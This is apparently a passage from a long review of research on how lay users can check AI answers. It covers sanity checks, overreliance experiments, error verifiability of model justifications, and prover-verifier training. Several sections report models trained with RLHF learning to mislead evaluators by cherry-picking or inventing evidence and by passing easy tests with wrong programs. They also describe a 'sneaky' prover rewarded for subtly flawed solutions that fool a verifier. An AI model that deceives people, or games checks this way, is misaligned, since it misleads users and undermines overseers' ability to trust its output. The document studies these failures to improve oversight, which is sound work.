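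The gift card had no such effect on the calculator's users, perhaps because they had no reason to expect errors, whereas the maze participants had seen the AI make mistakes during training. Someone who believes that calculators are always right sets *q* at zero, so no reward makes checking worthwhile. This reasoning and Lijo's model of checking both suggest that people will check less as an AI model improves.

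Accepting a wrong answer isn't always a bad decision. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. An uncertain person should rely on that AI, even though it will occasionally be wrong. A sensible aim is to have people check answers where errors are likely or would have serious consequences, and to make those checks easy.

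The cost-benefit account explains when people will use an available check. Fok and Weld address whether an explanation provides one, arguing that explanations help only if they allow verification. They treat verifiability as a matter of degree. A path that covered only 90 percent of the way to a maze's exit would probably still save enough work to be useful. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, they predict that a path to one exit won't help, because the user would still have to find paths to the other two. Paths to all three would let the user compare them.

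Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested both accounts in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* In experiments with 1,626 people, an AI about as accurate as the participants helped them judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations for reviews usually highlighted influential words, while those for logic questions were short arguments that one of the researchers wrote or condensed from a test-preparation book.

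Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. Both accounts predict this, because reading an argument about a logic question takes about as much effort as thinking about the question, and a highlighted word doesn't show whether a review is positive. The result isn't independent support for Fok and Weld's argument, since both worked on the experiment and based their argument partly on this result.

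Neither account fully explains what happened when the AI was wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions that the AI got wrong, people who saw an explanation of its recommended answer did worse than people who saw only its confidence. If they had decided the explanation wasn't worth reading, it should have made no difference. It seems to have persuaded them, as explanations also did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. On the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong, possibly because people found most of its mistakes there obvious.

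Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers weren't significantly more accurate, since they still had to find the right answer themselves. This is a larger problem for lay users. Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*, a user alone is right with probability *h*, and a perfect check tells them when to reject the AI's answer. Together they are right with probability

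$$a + (1-a)h.$$

In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI that is right 10 percent of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80 to 82 percent, because the person can check each of its answers and replace the wrong ones with their own. A lay user who could never have produced the answer can't do this, so checking leaves their accuracy equal to the AI's. Checking can stop them from acting on a wrong answer, but they have to find the right one elsewhere.

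### Making people think first

A designer can make it harder to skip thinking instead of making checks easier. One way is to have people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Psychologists call such measures *cognitive forcing*. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which forcing reduced people's reliance on both wrong and correct suggestions. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In the first calculator experiment, a four-second delay before each answer did not significantly affect suspicion.

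In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared ordinary advice from GPT-4o with three other ways of presenting it. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw the advice, and answered again. One group saw the ordinary advice, a second also saw a warning to verify it, a third saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth got guidance that didn't state the answer directly, so they had to work it out.

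These measures reduced overreliance, but they generally also made people less likely to follow correct advice. A test needs correct answers as well as wrong ones to show whether people are judging better or just becoming more suspicious. Only the plain warning helped people decide better when to rely on the advice, and only on the logic questions. Withholding the answer made people rely more on themselves but took significantly more time. Participants' confidence also tended to rise more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice.

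The experiment can't show whether thinking first helps, because everyone answered alone first, including the people who saw ordinary advice. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It compared a standard chatbot with Engage-to-Unlock, which withholds the AI's help until people engage with the task. The 398 participants evaluated passages, some with flaws. Those who used Engage-to-Unlock correctly classified 90.4 percent of the flaws they detected, compared with 78.1 percent for those who used the standard chatbot.

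People using Engage-to-Unlock didn't detect more flaws than people using the standard chatbot, however. The published percentages imply that both groups found about 49 percent of them. People both detected and correctly classified 44.2 percent of flaws with Engage-to-Unlock and 38.3 percent with the standard chatbot, but the difference wasn't significant. The figure was 44.7 percent in another condition matched for time, so the extra time may have mattered as much as the engagement.

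These results suggest that extra thought doesn't help much if people have nothing to test the answer with. Fok and Weld expect forcing to work better alongside explanations that are easy to verify, because these reduce the effort it requires. A sanity check could do this by giving people something specific to do while they wait.

### Who should carry out the check

A model can either report that an answer passed a check or leave the last step of the check to the user. Suppose a model makes error C in the kettle problem, using a temperature rise of 100 degrees instead of 80. With the first design, the user might see "Checked: water already at 100 °C takes no time to heat." This takes a second to read, but the user has to trust that the model ran the check on the same solution. With the second design, the user first works out how long water already at 100 °C should take to heat, then sees that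 the model's solution gives 314 seconds. This takes brief thought, but the user can see the contradiction.

The maze results provide some evidence that an answer should leave the user as little checking work as possible. The written path left the most work and didn't reduce overreliance. The highlighted path left only the search for a crossed wall and did reduce overreliance in the largest mazes. In another version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, which in effect marked the system's mistake for the user. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but the group was very small and the study was exploratory.

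The colour change worked because it marked every mistake and nothing else. A real model can't do this reliably. If its answer failed a check, it would normally correct the answer before showing it, so users would see almost nothing but passes. The checking would still help users, because fewer wrong answers would reach them, but they couldn't pick out the remaining wrong answers using a label that appears on almost every answer.

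Such a label could also discourage people from checking for themselves because they trust it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and users would catch half of those on their own and accept the other 50. If the model first removes 60 of the wrong answers, and users still catch half of the remaining 40, they accept only 20. But if the label makes them stop checking, they accept all 40, only 10 fewer than without the model's check.

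The o1 solution from the engineering course shows how a wrong answer can come with a check that passes. After choosing its components, o1 put the values back in and confirmed that the source supplied zero at both ends of the load's range. The arithmetic was right, but the problem didn't require zero at the ends; o1 had chosen that condition itself. The task was to minimize the worst case, which occurs in the middle of the range. The check didn't test the middle, so it couldn't show a reader whether the design was the best one. It isn't known whether the passing check reassured the students who found no errors.

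None of these experiments compared telling users that a check passed with having them finish the check themselves, or measured whether the words "check passed" lead people to accept more wrong answers. Indirect evidence gives some cause for concern. In the study by Law and colleagues, for example, program code raised participants' ratings of a chatbot's claims, even though more than half of the participants had little or no programming experience. Until someone tests the two designs directly, a reasonable compromise is for the model to do the calculation and show the result beside the condition the user set, so that the user only has to compare the two.

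### Whether checking requires the skills that AI erodes

Even a well-designed check may fail if people lose the skills they need to judge it. Osano raises this objection for university mathematics, where students are supposed to verify what AI produces. Many kinds of verification require skills that students build by doing the work themselves, so if they hand that work to AI too early, they may never become able to check it. Osano compares this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "ironies of automation" in 1983. Automation leaves people responsible for monitoring the machine but takes away the practice that would make them good at it.

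Osano cites a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students. Those with unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4 did better on practice problems than students who never had the tutor, but worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers didn't show this harm. The experiment makes the objection plausible, but it was one short study that measured how well students solved problems rather than how well they checked answers, so it doesn't show that the ability to run simple checks declines.

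People may also not realise they need to check. Osano cites research in which students' confidence in their understanding of technical material was only weakly related to how well they understood it. Someone who reads a wrong solution and thinks they understand it has no obvious reason to test it.

Osano also gives a reply to this objection, which is that bounded checks, such as putting a proposed solution back into an equation, require much less competence than the work itself. The objection is weaker for lay users in one respect, because they never had the professional skills that AI might erode. They need arithmetic and some knowledge of everyday quantities, and if a model attaches a check to every answer, they don't have to decide when one is needed.

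But easy checks still require some skill. Detecting the calculator's errors took no advanced mathematics, yet the more numerate students were more likely to become suspicious. Osano proposes that students should delegate to AI only what they can verify independently. Under the same rule, lay users could rely on AI for the ticket puzzle, where they can put the answer back into the question, but not for choosing between two models of population growth, where they would need an expert to judge the choice.

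## How well present models' justifications expose their errors

Chatbots usually give worked steps or reasons with their answers, even when they offer no way to check them. If these justifications made mistakes easy to see, lay users would need separate checks less. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures their *error verifiability*, which is how much a justification helps a reader tell correct answers from wrong ones.

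### Scoring a justification

Calculating the score requires two judgments of each answer, first from a reader who hasn't seen the justification and then from a reader who has. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the reader without the justification judged it correctly. For each group, they calculate how often the reader with the justification judges correctly. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

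| The answer is | Without the justification, the reader | Correct judgments with the justification |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | accepts it | 0.60 |
| wrong | rejects it | 0.80 |
| right | rejects it | 0.50 |
| right | accepts it | 0.95 |

The score is the plain average of the four, however many answers each group contains:

$$\frac{0.60 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.95}{4} \approx 0.71.$$

If a model is right 90 percent of the time, a reader who accepts everything it says judges 90 percent of the answers correctly but catches no errors. That reader's four group scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the overall score is 0.50, the same as for a reader who tosses a coin. A reader who ignores the justification and repeats the earlier judgment also gets 0.50, from group scores of 0, 1, 0 and 1.

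However, a score above 0.50 doesn't prove that the justification helped. A reader could ignore every justification, judge each answer by their own reasoning, and be right 80 percent of the time whatever the answer. Every group's score, and the overall score, would then be about 0.80. The score is therefore most useful for comparing two justifications for the same answers, and less useful for comparing models that gave different answers.

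Zhu and colleagues used 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH500 contains competition mathematics, and MMLU, MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge. The judges were three language models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They could reason briefly in writing before deciding when they saw only an answer, but had to answer yes or no at once when they also saw the justification.

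### What post-training does to the score

Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns to produce answers that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. Zhu and colleagues followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through these stages and concluded that their accuracy rose a great deal while error verifiability stagnated.

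Their detailed results are more favourable than that. For both Tulu and OLMo, the score rose from the base model to the final one on all four benchmarks reported for each model, by between 0.05 and 0.13. Most of the gain came from the judges becoming much better at recognising right answers. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, the score fell only on the grade-school problems, from 0.854 to 0.823 for Tulu and from 0.799 to 0.782 for OLMo.

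The group scores changed more consistently at that stage. In all eight cases, preference optimization made the judges more likely to accept answers they had rejected without the justification, whether those answers were right or wrong. For Tulu on the grade-school problems, the judges' success with wrong answers they had at first accepted also fell, from 0.717 to 0.602. The justifications seem to have become more convincing for right and wrong answers alike, which lowers both the catch rate and the false alarm rate.

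Training a model on human judgments can make its errors harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to argue for one of two answers to a question about a long passage. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a reward that imitated human judgments of such arguments. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent. Both figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. According to the evaluators' feedback, the trained model cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence and made consistent but untrue arguments.

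They also trained a model to write programs and rewarded it when a program passed its two simplest tests. Evaluators could run the programs on their own test cases, yet the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points after the model's training. Some partly wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. This matters for sanity checks because a model rewarded for passing easy tests can learn to pass them without getting the answer right. Both models were small and are now old, so the experiment doesn't show how often current assistants mislead people.

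### Stronger models and their remaining errors

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven finished models and found that the more accurate ones tended to score lower. The table gives the results for five of them on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects.

| Model | Answers right | Catch rate for wrong answers that judges accepted without the justification | Catch rate for wrong answers that judges rejected without it | Score |
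|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 56% | 48% | 84% | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 33% | 66% | 0.63 |
| Grok 4 | 72% | 7% | 20% | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 17% | 35% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% | 5% | 28% | 0.56 |

The fourth column shows how often the judges accepted wrong answers that they had rejected when they saw the answer alone. They accepted four out of five after seeing Grok 4's justifications, and about one in six after seeing OLMo's. Some of these reversals may come from the instruction to answer at once when the justification was present, but that instruction was the same for every model.

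Stronger models' errors may be harder to spot because the questions are harder, not because the justifications are more misleading. A stronger model gets the easier questions right, so its remaining errors are probably on harder questions, where any justification would be difficult to judge. To tell whether the questions or the justifications are responsible, one would have to compare different models' justifications for the same wrong answers. The engineering students who examined chatbot solutions had a similar experience, with errors that seemed rarer and harder to see in the later model's work.

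The pattern also has exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick got 90 percent of the competition problems right and had the highest score of all seven models on them, 0.83. Qwen3 had the lowest, 0.52. Zhu and colleagues list it among the frontier models, although they used its version with 8 billion parameters. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 got at most 2 percent of the competition problems wrong, so their results for wrong answers rest on few examples, and even a handful of mistakes in the answer key would affect them. The results for MMLU are more reliable because every model made many mistakes on it. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study doesn't show whether the newest ones do better.

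A lay user who finds a strong model's justification convincing has learned little about whether the answer is right, because the model's justifications for wrong answers are convincing too.

### Rewriting the justification

Zhu and colleagues then used a small model, Tulu 3.1, to rewrite only the justifications of three small models. They left the answers, right and wrong, unchanged, which makes this a better test of the justifications themselves.

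Three of the methods changed only the style: one split the reasoning into numbered steps, one made the language more formal, and one removed repetition and filler. On the grade-school problems, each method lowered the scores of all three models, by 0.015 to 0.080. On the other benchmarks, the effects were small or mixed. Removing repetition and filler lowered scores the most on the grade-school problems. With Llama 3.1's original justifications, the judges caught 56 percent of the wrong answers they had accepted without a justification, but only 37 percent with the shortened ones. This may be because awkward or repetitive passages give readers a second chance to notice that something doesn't fit.

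Another method rewrote a model's least confident answers to sound unsure, measuring confidence in three ways, including asking the model for a number. The models' confidence didn't separate their wrong answers from their right ones well enough to be useful. If it had, rewriting only some of the answers should have worked best. Usually the best choice was to rewrite all or none of them, and the gain was typically below 0.02. Choosing the best of five candidate answers by length, number of steps or confidence didn't raise the score consistently either.

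The method that worked for mathematics is called *reflect-and-rephrase*. The rewriting model compares the original solution with several others to the same question and notes where they disagree and which steps look doubtful. It then rewrites the justification to make the doubtful steps visible, while keeping the final answer.

Suppose a model makes error C in the kettle problem and answers 314 seconds, while most of the other solutions give 251 seconds. The rewritten justification might include a warning that the rise of 100 degrees is uncertain because the water doesn't start at 0 °C, but it would still give 314 seconds. In a real product, a developer would presumably use the disagreement to correct the answer. Leaving it wrong makes sense in an experiment that tests whether readers notice the error.

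Reflect-and-rephrase raised the score on both mathematics benchmarks for all three models, by 0.02 to 0.08. On the grade-school problems, most of the gain came from wrong answers that the judges had accepted when they saw no justification. For Tulu, the judges caught 61 percent of these after rewriting, up from 42 percent. The score gains are modest compared with the variation between measurements. Different parts of the paper give the finished Tulu model scores of 0.839, 0.788 and 0.757 on the grade-school problems, a spread about as large as the biggest gain. The rise in all six comparisons is better evidence for the method than the size of any one increase.

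The method resembles a sanity check because it compares the answer with something outside the original working, and wrong answers are more likely to fail the comparison. But a right answer can fail too, if most of the other solutions contain the same mistake. And if every solution uses the heat capacity of ice, the comparison won't reveal error D.

A sanity check also differs in giving the user a test to carry out and something familiar to compare the result with. In this method, the rewriting model is instructed not to mention the other solutions, so the user sees a warning but not the evidence behind it. The method would be closer to a sanity check if it turned the disagreement into a question the user could answer, such as "The water starts at 20 °C. How many degrees must it rise to reach 100 °C?"

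Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions in explanations, since these made people somewhat less likely to accept wrong answers. Reflect-and-rephrase goes further by finding contradictions between solutions, which a user who reads only one of them can't see.

Comparing several solutions didn't work consistently for factual questions. It lowered Tulu's score by 0.069 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often draw confident but false answers. The comparison can reveal a slip in arithmetic, but a model may repeat the same error each time it tries to recall a fact. For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check every claim in the justification. The rewriting model then inserted a note after each claim that was wrong or that Claude couldn't verify. This raised all three models' scores by 0.03 to 0.09 on both benchmarks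 tested.

Even so, the judges still accepted about half of the wrong MMLU answers from Llama 3.1 that they had accepted when shown no justification. The fact-checker may have missed some errors, or the notes may not have made clear that the final answer was wrong. The fact-checker was also much stronger than the models it checked, and a user with access to it could have asked it the question directly. The readers were responding to a warning rather than finding the error themselves, as with the red markings in the experiment by Law and colleagues.

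### Language models as stand-in readers

Nearly all of these results depend on language models reacting to justifications roughly as people do. To test this, Zhu and colleagues compared the model judges with 19 undergraduates on 40 solutions to competition problems of medium difficulty. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight different answers with one. They had about three minutes per answer and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper.

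The students judged 83.6 percent of the answers correctly without justifications and 80.9 percent with them. With 152 judgments of each kind, the difference is about four judgments, far too few to show that justifications did harm. But the justifications didn't clearly help either, even though they gave the students much more information to judge by.

Agreement between the students and the judges was moderate. Zhu and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 when the judges saw only the answer but could reason before responding, and 0.50 when they saw the answer with a justification. When the judges had to respond to a bare answer immediately, kappa was close to 0 and they were right only 55 percent of the time.

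Much of that last result follows from how Zhu and colleagues chose the 40 solutions, though they take it as a sign that the judges need time to reason to match the students' ability. They used the models' own immediate judgments to select ten answers for each of the four groups, so by design those judgments were correct about half the time. Almost any second attempt would do better on answers chosen because a judge often got them wrong, so the rise in the judges' accuracy from 55 to 85 percent with justifications overstates how much justifications help a weak reader.

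The students weren't lay users either. To take part, they had to pass a test on judging AI solutions to similar problems, and they needed to get at least four out of five of the competition problems right. Their accuracy on bare answers suggests that they could work out many of the problems in their heads. The study therefore gives moderate support for using language models in place of mathematically able students. It provides very little evidence about people who couldn't have solved the problems. Those people have the most to gain from a good justification and may be the easiest to mislead.

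Other attempts to replace people with language models give reasons for caution. In *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 99 members of the public questions about hospital discharge summaries. They then had four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer as people of various backgrounds. On questions about the facts in the summaries, every model's answers were closer to those of people with a college degree than to those of people without one. The models also chose "I don't know" less often than people did, which makes them poor substitutes for people who are confused.

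*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested whether models could reproduce people's decisions to rely on an AI. In the original human experiment, people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to use it or look the answer up. On college mathematics, they relied on the AI 90 percent of the time when it sounded certain and 15 percent when it sounded unsure. The corresponding figures were 95 and 83 percent for Phi 3.5, and 5 and 0 percent for Qwen 7B. In a separate test with larger models, the closest match to people was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. These were open models, mostly weaker than the judges Zhu and colleagues used, and the task was different, but the study shows that a model can be a plausible reader and still differ greatly from people in how much it trusts an answer.

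The largest comparison, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical problems and had most of them consult a chatbot. The chatbots named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when given the whole description directly. People using the chatbots named one less than 35 percent of the time. Simulated users did better, but their results were only weakly related to those of real users. One cause of the real users' poor results was that they left out important symptoms, which isn't a problem when someone only reads a justification. But they also failed to tell the correct suggestions from the wrong ones, which a lay user must do with any AI answer.

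Language models are still useful for comparing many versions of a justification cheaply. If a rewrite doesn't help a capable model find errors, it probably isn't worth testing on people first. A rewrite that does help still has to be tested on lay users, because the share of errors that models catch doesn't reliably predict the share that lay users will catch.

### Interactive layouts

Language models can't easily test visual changes. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 university students solutions to grade-school word problems in one of four layouts. One was plain text, and the other three were interactive. Of these, one divided the text into steps that appeared one at a time, one showed the reasoning as lines of simple code, and one drew it as a diagram, with numbers in boxes and arrows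 for the calculations between them. All three put the question and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

One of the problems is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom that is ten 6-inch tiles wide and twenty long. A diagram can use arrows to show the width converted from 10 tiles to 60 inches to 5 feet, the length from 20 tiles to 120 inches to 10 feet, and the two combined into an area of 50 square feet. If the solution left one measurement in inches, its arrow from inches to feet would be missing.

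Each student judged ten solutions. Nine contained a planted error, each of a different type, and one was correct. When students called a solution wrong, they also had to name the faulty step.

| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
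| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The figures for judging solutions are hard to interpret because a student who called every solution wrong would have been right 90 percent of the time, more often than students with any of the layouts. Calling 79 percent of the solutions wrong at random would match the plain-text group's accuracy, and calling 94.5 percent wrong would match the diagram group's. The layouts could therefore have raised accuracy just by making students more inclined to call any solution wrong. A test with more correct solutions can separate this *response bias* from real skill. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say they wanted to cover all nine types of error without tiring the students.

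Identifying the faulty step is stronger evidence because the solutions had four to seven steps, so a suspicious student who guessed would usually miss the faulty one. The increase from 66.1 to 85.2 percent suggests that the diagram helped students find what was wrong. It doesn't measure how often the layouts led students to reject correct solutions, since each student saw only one.

The reported statistics also contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues give the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 with *p* = 0.004, for judging solutions, identifying the faulty step and time taken. Three different outcomes would almost never produce exactly the same value, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. Their separate comparisons of each layout with plain text do have different values, and all are significant for judging solutions and identifying the faulty step, but none is for time.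 The layouts also made no significant difference for any single type of error, which is unsurprising because each student saw only one example of each type.

### Whether presentation helps

Zhu and colleagues conclude that changing a justification's appearance but not its content doesn't help readers catch errors, while Zhou and colleagues found that new layouts did help. The studies changed different things for different readers, which helps reconcile the results.

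The rewritten justifications were still paragraphs or lists of text, and the judges were language models. A person can lose their place in a long solution or forget a number from the question by the fifth step. Colours, boxes and a summary beside the text deal with those problems. A language model receives the whole text at once, without the colours, so a test with language models as judges could easily miss these benefits. The students in the study by Zhu and colleagues saw only the original justifications, so it isn't known whether the stylistic rewrites would have helped them.

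The interactive layouts placed the question's numbers beside the working, which gave readers something to compare it with. A student could see, without scrolling back, that the question gave 6 inches and the solution used 8. Back-substitution works partly for the same reason.

However, colour alone can make errors harder to catch. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight facts in the question and use matching highlights in the solution, which inspired the coloured numbers in the interactive layouts. They asked 63 students to judge solutions, drawn from equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with or without the highlights. With highlights, students decided about 25 percent faster and wrongly rejected 15.5 percent of correct answers, compared with 21.2 percent without. But they caught only 54.8 percent of wrong answers, compared with 72.2 percent without. The highlights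 showed that the solution used facts from the question, and students seem to have taken this as a sign that it used them correctly.

By these figures, highlights would increase correct judgments overall if more than about 75 percent of a model's answers were right, as is common, but users would still accept many more of its errors. In a test where nine out of ten solutions were wrong, the same rates would have lowered accuracy from about 73 to 58 percent, but the interactive layouts raised it. Either the summary, separate steps and diagram helped enough to outweigh the effect of the colours, or students who kept meeting errors stopped trusting the colours. A balanced test of the interactive layouts could show which explanation is right.

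The students in both experiments could also do the mathematics. A good layout improves a solution's *legibility*, or how easily a reader can follow it and spot its errors. Prover-verifier training tries to do the same by improving the text itself. Legibility helps readers who would recognise the error once they looked at the right step. In the kettle problem, showing the starting temperature of 20 °C beside a "rise" of 100 degrees could help many lay users find error C. Error D would look just as reasonable in a diagram as in a paragraph, because the reader would still have to know that 2,100 is the heat capacity of ice.

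## Training a model against a weaker checker

A developer could train a model to write solutions whose errors are easier to find, rather than change its justifications afterwards with new layouts or rewrites. This training requires judging a very large number of solutions, and people are too slow and expensive to do it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used a small language model instead. Their method, developed at OpenAI, adapts the *prover-verifier game*, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A stronger model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and the small model, the *verifier*, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues wanted to know whether solutions that a weak model can check are also easier for people to check.

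Training a model against a checker can lead people to accept more of its wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tried one reward that imitated human judgments of arguments and another based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots' answers. With the second, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. That reward stayed fixed during training, so the model could keep exploiting any weakness it found. In prover-verifier training, the reward also depends on whether the answer is right, and the researchers keep retraining the checker on the solutions that fooled it.

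### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues call a prover's solutions checkable by a given verifier if two conditions hold. *Completeness* means the prover answers every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all of its solutions. *Soundness* means the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write, including a prover trained to fool the verifier.

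Casting out nines shows why soundness is stricter than a high catch rate. It catches most random errors, but someone who knows how it works can get a wrong answer past it every time by swapping two digits. A sound check catches every error, including those designed to pass it. Completeness requires a prover that never makes a mistake and a check with a false alarm rate of zero on the prover's solutions.

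No language model meets these standards. Kirchner and colleagues settle for a prover that is usually right, a verifier that usually accepts its correct solutions, and attacks that seldom succeed. They prove that, in an idealised version of the game, both conditions hold exactly when the players reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution, and real training is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. The theorem explains why the method might work, but experiments are needed to show that it does.

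### A round of training

The experiment used grade-school word problems with known answers, half to train the verifier and half to train the prover. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, but the main verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

Each round starts by training the verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions to the same problems, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher. At first, these solutions come from the prover from before the game, and the wrong ones contain its ordinary mistakes.

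The researchers next train the prover, which plays one of two roles depending on its instructions. In the *helpful* role, they reward it for correct solutions that the verifier rates as convincing. In the *sneaky* role, they instruct it to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and reward it for wrong solutions that the verifier rates as convincing.

The researchers then add solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data and start again from the original models. A trick that fooled the last verifier now appears among the examples of wrong solutions, so the sneaky prover has to find a new one.

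In the reward, let *s* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role, with the solution itself included in the average. A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. Then

$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,} \\ -s & \text{if } s > 0 \text{ and it does not,} \\ -1 & \text{if } s \le 0. \end{cases}$$

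Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the kettle problem, with the invented scores below. Their average is 1.0.

| Solution | Score | *s* | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 seconds, clear working | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 314 seconds (error C), clear working | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 251 seconds, muddled working | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| 1,004,640,000 seconds (error A) | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |

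In the helpful role, the muddled but correct solution earns less than the clear but wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately, because putting convincingness first worked better in practice. When they tried a reward that put correctness first, the helpful and sneaky solutions stayed so different in style that a very small model could easily tell them apart. They suspect that a verifier trained on such solutions learns to recognise the sneaky style instead of looking for errors. With the reward that put convincingness first, the two styles were almost indistinguishable by the last round.

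### What people could check

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover for correct answers alone in OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Its accuracy rose sharply, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones. The judges' accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where users most need to catch errors.

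In the main human test, 75 contractors had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. They made 15,983 judgments on a roughly even mix of right and wrong solutions from different stages of training. Over the rounds of checkability training, the contractors became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions. Kirchner and colleagues present these results as charts, without exact percentages.

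By the end, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as those the model had written before any of this training, and the model had become much better at the problems. The method therefore preserved legibility but didn't improve it. That is still valuable, because training for correctness alone made solutions harder to check.

The test also left out about a third of the problems because the model had solved them either every time or never, so there were no right and wrong solutions to compare. The contractors could presumably have solved grade-school problems themselves with a little more time, so the experiment shows that hurried people can benefit, but it doesn't show that people who lack the knowledge to solve the problem can.

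The wrong solutions in the main test contained the helpful prover's natural mistakes. Only an earlier pilot had people judge the sneaky prover's solutions, which is necessary to test whether they can be as hard to fool as soundness requires. Ten contractors had one minute per solution and judged them reasonably accurately in the early rounds, but less accurately in later ones. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed".

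If the decline is real, the same training made honest solutions easier to judge and deceptive ones harder. A developer would release the model only in its helpful role, but both roles share the same weights, so the released model would also have had a lot of practice writing convincing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using this ability to produce subtly flawed solutions for training AI critics. The flaws did become subtler. When GPT-4 graded small portions of the sneaky solutions, the worst portion stayed clearly bad from round to round, while the rest improved.

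### How weak the checker should be

Training went similarly with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but the larger ones were harder to fool. After the first round, a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size withstood every attack the researchers tried, while one a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4.

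With a verifier only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced nonsense. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. A solution from this training opened with a long passage about introducing "some useful notations" and concluded that the answer was 385 dollars. Checking the units would expose the error, but this kind of padding had apparently been enough to get a high score from the verifier.

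Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate but wrote solutions that were hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily exploit the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, while a verifier that is too weak may be unable to check the solutions. They can't rule out that other training settings would have worked.

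This complicates the use of a small model as a substitute for a lay user. A developer can choose the size of the verifier but not how much the user knows. A verifier capable enough to make training stable may already contain knowledge that the user lacks.

### The legibility tax and the translator

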